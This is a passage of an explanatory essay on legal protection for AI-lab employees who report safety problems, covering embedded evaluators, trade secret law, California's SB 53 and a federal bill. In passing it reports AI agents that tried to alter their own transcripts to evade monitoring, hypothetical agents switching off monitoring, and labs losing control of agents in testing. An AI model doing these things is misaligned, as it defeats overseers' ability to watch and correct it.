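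The publication terms could otherwise have been worse, since readers may at least learn that evidence was withheld, and roughly where, though not what it was. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. METR may also disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depended on it. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR used that right to print a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

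The companies choose which outside evaluators to let in. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

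METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report suggests that those ties haven't stopped it from disagreeing in public. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A nuclear inspector works for a government agency, and the plant's owner can't end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, whereas an AI company can narrow a pilot or let it lapse. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to say whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

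The OpenAI pilots also cover different subjects from a regulator's inspection. Apollo's six evaluators are studying whether models try to undermine their developers. Their questions would not cover misconduct by people, such as a team leader having an engineer write a script to approve experiments automatically. METR's role at Anthropic is closer to an inspector's, since Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. But Anthropic set those commitments itself, and METR cannot penalize the company for breaking them.

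### What employees can tell an inspector

All of these checks rely at some point on what the company chooses to show. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the non-public information that each company approved. This was far more access than outsiders usually get, but an outside team would still struggle to tell whether a company had an even more capable model that it hadn't mentioned, whereas anyone who had helped train that model would know.

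Inspectors therefore have good reason to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By her reading of the terms, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to speak to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

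OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can use a process to get a statement from the company about things they have learned informally.

That may be adequate for research on how models behave, but it is nearly useless for someone who wants to report her own managers, because the company would learn that she had made contact before she had explained what was wrong. Colleagues on the list can speak more freely, but OpenAI approved them. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly, which would avoid some of this problem because a routine meeting with everyone on a team doesn't single anyone out.

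Even a pre-approved employee's account would be hard to publish. If she told Apollo about the approval script, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule protects the company against rumour, and an investigator would want corroboration anyway. She could point Apollo to the approval log, which would settle the matter if Apollo had permission to read it. If it didn't, and OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could tell the public that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

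Required reports would make a complaint to a regulator more useful, because they give an employee a specific claim to contradict. Without them, she might only be able to say that supervision of the agents seemed poor. If her employer has told the state that an expert reviews every change to the training process, she can say that this is false and name the week the reviews stopped. But she would first need to know what the company had told the state, and the quarterly summaries of internal risk that New York requires are confidential.

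## The case for limiting what employees may disclose

An employee who tells a regulator that her company's report is false may have to describe work the company keeps secret. The argument for limits is mostly about how much she may reveal and to whom, and some supporters of whistleblower laws also make this argument.

### Secrets small enough to memorise

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people are surely trying to steal them and may be succeeding (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking the government for help against industrial espionage, particularly by China, not discussing whistleblowers. But the size of these secrets matters for whistleblowing too, because a company can watch for someone copying a model's weights, which are enormous files, while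 an employee can memorize a few lines of code.

LawAI, a legal think tank, wants stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, but its *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a carelessly drafted law could expose trade secrets and dangerous information. If a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire an engineer from a competitor and ask her how her old employer trained its systems, and the old employer would have no remedy. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or a foreign power reproduce it.

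Companies also have reason to see their own staff as a threat. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, accusing him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings there often covered proprietary research and confidential plans, and he had no authority to attend them. He has pleaded not guilty. A judge agreed in November to release him on $1 million bail, and the trial is due in January, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). In the motion for his release, his lawyer said prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets.

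The case does not involve whistleblowing, but a company that fears hidden recorders will probably let fewer people into sensitive meetings and watch more closely for unusual copying. Those precautions also reduce what an honest employee can learn and make it riskier for her to collect evidence.

### Mistaken reports and closed meetings

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

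Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the letter in a series of posts, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he thought the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He also thought that releasing a lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous" even when well intended. He would have accepted a narrower request to be able to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

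The letter's request was more limited than Achiam's description suggests. Its signatories wrote that reports should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and accepted that staff should start with an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public. Mowshowitz denies that this amounts to carte blanche, but thinks it goes too far, because the threat of disclosure would be very damaging and no company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. At a minimum, he would protect people who sound the alarm from lawsuits and blacklisting.

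Achiam worries partly about employees' judgement. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, makes a milder version of the point in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), saying that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but "lack the broader context" of their company's priorities. For example, an engineer who sees that her team skipped a test may not know that another team ran an equivalent one. The argument could naturally be extended to say that staff misjudge risks outside their own field, such as a programmer alarmed by a biology result, though neither Achiam nor Debevoise goes that far.

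This objection matters less when a rule is about procedure. An employee who reports that no person approved an experiment doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the experiment was. Her judgement matters more if the law protects her only when the risk she reports is serious enough.

Weak or dishonest reports also take up investigators' time. Debevoise notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays some informants a share of the penalties it collects, highlighted frivolous award claims in its 2025 report to Congress. These claims were requests for payment, so they don't show how often tips are wrong. Baker and colleagues accept that rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations, and suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. A false report would then earn nothing, but an official would still have to check it.

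How long a report takes to check depends heavily on what it contains. If the engineer in the earlier example tells a regulator that a script approved 400 experiments and names the log that proves it, an official with access to the log might check the claim in an afternoon. A complaint that the company supervises its agents badly could take weeks to check and yield nothing. Even so, Debevoise advises companies to take vague and inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless complaint may contain one legitimate concern.

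Achiam also expected managers to react by keeping safety staff out of sensitive discussions. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings," he wrote, if colleagues think you might wreck their launch. If he is right, a law meant to encourage reports could leave the people best able to recognise a breach with less information. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay the launch but trusting her to be reasonable.

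Her reply only partly answers Achiam. She was describing objections made inside the company, and a manager might welcome a colleague who could delay a launch but still exclude one who might call a regulator. Achiam, however, was making a prediction, and he gave no evidence that managers had behaved this way.

Confidentiality can also suppress criticism of labs. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, wrote in the same debate that many lab employees felt unable to criticise labs honestly outside a small circle. She thought one of the main reasons was that confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what people see at work. Labs can also discourage critics informally, such as by becoming less keen to collaborate with them.

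OpenAI now publishes a policy that forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns and recognises their right to make "protected disclosures". How far that protection should extend is largely a matter for legislators. California's legislators narrowed SB 53's protections late in the bill's passage, but the change alone doesn't show which of these arguments, if any, persuaded them.

### What trade secret law already allows

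LawAI defines a trade secret as information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. An employee who wrongfully discloses one can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. In the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Congress exempted some disclosures to the government (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)).

The exemption removes criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law", as quoted in Lexaris' *18 USC 1833*. To qualify, a person must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, and must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The official text on govinfo, a US government website, extends the exemption to contractors and consultants, and to court documents filed under seal.

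Suppose the engineer's script counts as a trade secret. The exemption would then work roughly as follows.

| What the engineer does | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Describes the script to a state regulator in confidence, as a suspected breach | Yes |
| Shows the script to her own lawyer for the same purpose | Yes |
| Sues over her dismissal for reporting, and files the script under seal | Yes |
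| Sends the script to a newspaper | No |
| Reveals secrets to a regulator to warn of a danger that breaks no law | No |
| Uses a colleague's password to copy the approval log | It does not excuse the unauthorised access |

The exemption weakens the argument that rivals and foreign states will benefit, at least where an employee reports a breach confidentially to an official. It would also cover more reports as governments regulated more of the work inside labs, because each new rule would make some lawful conduct a possible violation. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who represented several OpenAI employees without charge, pointed out that people have a right to report illegal activity but may have no right to report a danger that is legal. Mowshowitz concludes that even a hard-to-enforce safety rule would at least allow people to report violations.

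But the exemption leaves an employee exposed in other ways. It covers only liability under trade secret law, so her employer might still sue her for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but LawAI argues that the uncertainty can be enough to keep people quiet. The exemption also doesn't stop the company from firing her. And if she also had a grievance or hoped for a reward, the company's lawyers could use the word "solely" to dispute whether the exemption applies.

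An embedded assessor such as METR is not a government official and is not ordinarily the employee's attorney. The statute allows an employee to disclose information to an official "directly or indirectly", which might cover a go-between, but a cautious employee would want legal advice before relying on it.

An employee may never have heard of the exemption. Employers must mention it in contracts that govern confidential information, or have those contracts refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee, but it can't recover exemplary (punitive) damages or its legal fees.

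LawAI suggests filling the largest gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a rule. The protection would apply only if the employee reported to a designated government office or hotline that could handle secrets securely. A competitor that hired her for her knowledge would gain nothing from such a law, because telling the competitor her former employer's secrets would remain illegal.

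### Reports with agreed limits

Baker and colleagues would also limit the contents of a report. They designed their system for international agreements, under which a government might itself be hiding the violation. They therefore assume that an employer may watch its staff, tamper with their computers and block their messages. Their design has four parts:

1. The organisation under inspection and the inspectors agree in advance on what an employee may disclose. She may describe a suspected violation in general terms and give the information needed to investigate it. She may not transfer models, data or code digitally, except through technology that keeps them confidential.
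2. They also agree on what the inspectors may ask. If an inspector presses her for trade secrets, she can tell her employer.
3. The employer regularly sends relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, perhaps an office nearby. Every visit lasts the same time, so that a long conversation doesn't expose an informant.
4. During a visit, an employee can check what her employer has declared about her own work. In one version, she reads the declarations on a computer while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. The inspectors don't see the declarations either. They receive only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files, which lets them check that these declarations match what the employer has claimed elsewhere.

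The visits are necessary because encryption protects a message only while it travels, which doesn't help someone whose computer is compromised or who is typing in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues think anonymous internet tools may be enough for staff whom nobody is watching closely. Such tools may often be enough for a report to a domestic regulator.

A national law could adopt much of this with a fairly small staff. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. If each of them met an interviewer for 20 minutes every quarter, the meetings would take about 6,700 hours a year, roughly the work of four full-time interviewers. Covering suppliers would be much harder, since the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud company AWS each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would mainly invite the most relevant people to interviews.

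Under these limits, the engineer could report the approval script and name the log without revealing anything valuable to a rival. The inspectors would then get the log from the company using their own powers.

A ban on certain training methods would be harder to reconcile with limits on disclosure. An employee reporting a violation might have to explain the method in enough detail for an inspector to recognise it as forbidden, and that explanation could reveal a secret worth $100 million. A ban on digital transfers protects a model's weights much better than it protects an idea. The employee could instead tell inspectors where to look and let them examine the code under confidential conditions, but they would have to trust her account enough to start looking.

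The design also depends on the employer's cooperation. An employer could keep people who know about a violation away from the meetings, or send impostors in their place. Inspectors could check the visitors against publication records and test whether they know what their jobs require, and an impostor might also confess. A domestic regulator could make the visits compulsory, which would help if an employer refused outright. But Baker and colleagues concede that an organisation might confine a violation to a small, loyal group whose members would all lie, in which case even a perfectly secure channel would produce no report.

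Agreed limits on disclosure create a further risk for the employee. If she can't explain a problem without showing an inspector a page of code, her employer may argue that she has gone beyond what the agreement protects. A law based on this design would have to specify who decides such disputes and whether she would lose protection for an honest mistake.

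## Does California's SB 53 protect a report about internal AI research?

SB 53 protects most employees who report on research inside a lab if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law. If the company has broken no law, the Act protects a smaller group, and only when they report a possible catastrophe. It doesn't protect contractors, and it doesn't protect anyone for going to the press.

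SB 53 sets duties for AI companies, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. It also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2, on whistleblowers, to California's Labor Code, and leaves in place section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law for every industry (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Much of the protection for reports about internal research comes from that older law.

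### Two kinds of protected report

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of state or federal law. Because SB 53 is a state law, an employee in any job has this protection when she reports a breach of it.

The new sections also let a "covered employee" report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, even if the company has done nothing illegal. The Act defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

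| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | A violation of law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over her, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation | A person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
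| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Right to an anonymous internal channel | Unclear | Yes, at large frontier developers |

A covered employee can rely on both columns, but it isn't clear who counts as covered. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

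A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. Because a company that sends letters has to decide who should receive them, a letter is some evidence that the company regards the recipient as covered. An employee who doesn't get one may still be protected.

The danger she reports must also be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's general law protects people who report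 significant harm to even one person.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The Act requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. But an employee would still have to estimate the scale of something that has never happened, and her employer's lawyers could dispute the estimate.

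SB 53 protects some reports made before anyone is harmed, although the San Francisco Public Press also reported that it generally protects people only after someone has suffered harm. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong, and any employee can report a violation that has hurt nobody. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in the law do require actual harm, but the list defines who is a covered employee and doesn't limit what she may report.

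### How a company's framework becomes a rule

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but sets no direct rules for how a company should supervise its AI agents. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house. It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A company that fails to follow its framework breaks California law, so its employees can report the failure under section 1102.5.

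This is the main way the law applies to internal research. For example, a lab might promise in its framework that a named person will approve every experiment before AI agents start it, as a safeguard against losing control of the agents. The script in the earlier example, which approved 400 experiments automatically, would then be a violation that the engineer could report.

She would have a much weaker case if the company had promised only "appropriate human oversight" in its framework, because her team leader could argue that the script was appropriate. The company writes the framework, and vague promises give employees less to report. The company can also change a promise and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so an employee might unknowingly rely on a version that has already been replaced. The law could still protect a mistaken report if the employee's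 belief was reasonable.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. LawAI points out that because of these bans, employees can correct their employer's public safety claims for the first time, though only by telling the authorities or someone with authority inside the company.

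Outsiders can sometimes allege a breach from public information. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it launched a new coding model, which OpenAI denied. The group knew about the model and its "high" cybersecurity risk rating because OpenAI had made both public. It would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had kept the model for its own researchers.

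The state has no routine way to fill that gap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Media reports about an unreleased model are also likely to come from insiders.

### Four people who might report

**A capabilities engineer** who works on making models more capable and has no safety duties notices that agents are starting experiments without the approval that the company promised in its framework. She probably isn't a covered employee, but section 1102.5 protects her if she tells her manager, the Attorney General or the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. She doesn't have to tell her manager first. The protection applies only if her employment contract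 falls under California law, so a colleague in the company's London office would probably have to rely on British law.

**A contractor** who sees the same logs has no protection under section 1102.5 or SB 53. LawAI considers this a serious gap, because AI companies often use contractors for safety testing and even for management. A contractor who worked full-time for one lab under a long contract could argue in court that he was really an employee. The federal trade secret exemption would also help any contractor who reported the breach to an official in confidence, but it wouldn't stop the lab from ending his contract.

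He could use the public reporting form that the Office of Emergency Services must provide. But that form is for critical safety incidents, which a missed approval almost certainly isn't, and the office can choose whether to review reports from the public. Outside auditors, including embedded assessors such as METR's team at Anthropic, are in much the same position.

Suppose a safety researcher's company has followed its framework, but its models are improving much faster than she expected and she thinks the safety work can't keep up. She is probably a covered employee, but alarm about the pace of progress would not by itself meet the test of a specific and substantial danger.

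Her case would be stronger if she could connect the pace to one of the listed kinds of incident. For example, she might have test results showing that the newest agents can switch off their monitoring, and know that the company is about to give them access to outside networks. She could then describe how the agents might evade control and cause great damage. She could report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager, but the new sections don't list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for a report that alleges no violation. If California capped the pace of progress, she could simply report that the company had exceeded the cap.

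Neither law protects an employee who goes to a journalist, even if everything he says is true and the danger is imminent. He would be better protected if he went to the Attorney General. Going to a member of Congress is less certain to be protected. The Act protects covered employees who report to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term, and both LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress.

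If he reported to the Attorney General and then spoke to a journalist, the company could not lawfully punish him for the report. But it could say it fired him for revealing confidential information to the press, and a court might well believe it.

### Reporting anonymously

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable internal channel for anonymously reporting catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53's rules for developers. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

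This gives a safety researcher a way to reach the board without going through her manager. The monthly updates let her judge whether the company is taking her seriously. If she learns from three updates in a row only that the matter is under review, she may go to the Attorney General.

Anonymity may be hard to keep. If only 30 people can use the channel and four of them work on the model the report concerns, a manager could probably guess who wrote it. LawAI notes that the Act doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the writer. The company might also put its own lawyers, whose duty would be to the company, in charge of the channel.

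An employee can use the anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. LawAI warns that an employee could therefore make a proper anonymous report, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punishes her. An engineer who isn't a covered employee may not have access to the channel, although section 1102.5 would probably protect her if she used it to report a violation.

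Employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the outside channels for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General may share those reports with other state agencies, the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

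Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature an annual, anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The first summary should give some idea of whether people are using the law, though it may omit reports from engineers and other staff who relied on section 1102.5.

### What happens if the company retaliates

Suppose the company fires the engineer a month after she reports the script. If she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the company helps her because she may not have access to the messages in which her managers discussed firing her.

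She can also ask for a temporary court order before the case ends. For a covered employee, SB 53 requires the judge to consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

How much money a whistleblower could recover is less certain. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, points out that SB 53 doesn't expressly provide for back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. LawAI, however, expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages. The Act partly supports LawAI's view, because it lets employees combine its remedies with those in other California laws. Luskin accepts that employees may already be able to sue for a dismissal that violates public policy, but she expects companies to dispute what the new law adds. She also notes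 that SB 53 allows arbitration agreements, so an employee who has signed one might have to take the claim to a private arbitrator.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, while a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each breach of its framework, misleading statement or failure to report an incident. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes and $1 million in less than a day.

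A company that has broken its framework might therefore risk a small fine for retaliation to avoid a penalty a hundred times larger. A lawsuit and bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine. An employee who reports may also risk losing equity worth far more than her salary. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention companies taking back equity. But the law bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and an agreement that took away their equity for doing so would seem to fall under that ban.

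### Which companies the law covers

SB 53's duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI also had enough revenue to qualify as a large frontier developer, so by that count it was the only company that had to publish a framework and offer an anonymous reporting channel under SB 53.

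The number may have grown since, but outsiders can't easily check, because SB 53 has no register of frontier developers and doesn't require them to publish how much computing power they use. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations.

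Anthropic is probably still covered by the law. A single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never finishes or releases the model. The compute total also includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's statement about "most" models leaves room for one or more above the threshold, though it doesn't prove there is one. Anthropic described itself as a frontier developer when it supported the bill in 2025, and its revenue is easily high enough for it to be a large developer.

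The threshold also applies to individual models, so a company's framework must cover its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but need not cover smaller ones. If a covered company runs its research agents on a smaller model and nobody supervises them properly, the capabilities engineer may have no violation of SB 53 to report unless the framework also covers that model.

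The safety researcher would be in a better position, because the whistleblower sections define catastrophic risk using the term "foundation model", which has no minimum computing power. She could report a catastrophic danger from the smaller model as long as her employer was a frontier developer. If Kaplan's description of Claude is typical, this difference could affect a good deal of internal research.

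The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations criticised the thresholds for a different reason. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers that company.

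### How the protections became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required independent audits and protected contractors and advisers as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, the experts noted that a company might endanger people and violate its own policies without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider broader whistleblower protections.

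Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as employees. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments limited the new protections to covered employees. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several other changes from around that time:

- Companies would no longer need independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
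- Companies would send summaries of risks from internal models to the state in confidence, instead of publishing their assessments.
- Several kinds of critical safety incident would count only if they caused actual harm.

Together, these changes made enforcement depend more on whistleblowers but protected fewer of them. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described enforcement without audits as "hinging on whistleblowers" and incident reports.

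Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the San Francisco Public Press a partial explanation. He said AI companies had raised concerns about bad publicity and disclosure of proprietary information. In his view, protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly against companies, and the bill had to balance that risk against public safety. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, an industry group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", but the legislative records the newspaper obtained don't show who asked for which amendment.

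The Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups still objected to the bill. They argued that existing state and federal laws already protected AI employees who reported illegal conduct, and that a "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for a research field in which experts disagree about risk. Other critics thought the bill had become too weak. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition concerning, and Luskin wrote that the law's vague terms would make it "all but unusable for whistleblowers".

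Luskin's criticism applies more to the rules on catastrophic risk than to the law as a whole. She found it unclear what SB 53 meant by preserving existing protections, but the Act expressly keeps the right under section 1102.5 of employees who aren't covered to report violations of its rules. Those employees therefore lost less from the September amendments than contractors did. The employees lost protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when the company had broken no law.

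### After the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in tested SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The Institute for Progress also found that the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose it.

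The break-in did not clearly fit the law's definition of an incident that must be reported. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest match is the category for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, since the agents tried to alter their own transcripts. But such deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could have disputed. An employee who knew about the break-in before the public did would therefore have struggled to argue that OpenAI was breaking the law by failing to report it. Her report might still have been protected if OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework, or if she was a covered employee and reasonably believed that the agents could cause a catastrophe.

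Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that its proposals would require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford to comply.

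The proposals that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would not extend whistleblower protection to contractors or anyone else, but they would give employees more violations to report. An engineer who knew that nobody was monitoring a model during training could report this without first finding a promise in the company's framework that it had broken. In September, OpenAI also backed a California bill to create a system of independent safety assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The bill could restore some of the outside checking that legislators removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

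California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its testing and its public statements about safety. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

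Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Employees could help supply the missing information, and section 1102.5 protects those who give information about a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation.

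The case could also widen what employees may safely report. If the court accepts that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards violates the Unfair Competition Law, an employee who reports similar testing would probably be reporting a violation of state law. Section 1102.5 would then protect her even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the company had kept every promise in its framework and nobody could foresee 50 deaths.

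## Would federal bills or other laws protect more people?

California's whistleblower rules leave out contractors. When a danger breaks no law, they protect only some of the employees who report it, and only if the possible harm is catastrophic. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would narrow both gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. New York, Illinois and the European Union already protect some of the people California leaves out.

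### What S. 1792 covers

The bill would ban retaliation against people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

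These definitions cover work inside labs because they include the development of AI and apply even if a company has released nothing. The bill's definition of an AI system mentions software that exists mainly for AI research. The bill also sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so an engineer would not need to know whether a model had passed 10^26 operations.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups.

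The bill defines AI broadly enough to include a lot of ordinary machine learning, so it would apply to many employers not involved in frontier research. A bank clerk, for example, could use it to report that lending software breaks federal law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) still consider the burden on companies minimal, since an employer complies by not punishing people who make lawful reports.

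### A dangerous programme that breaks no law

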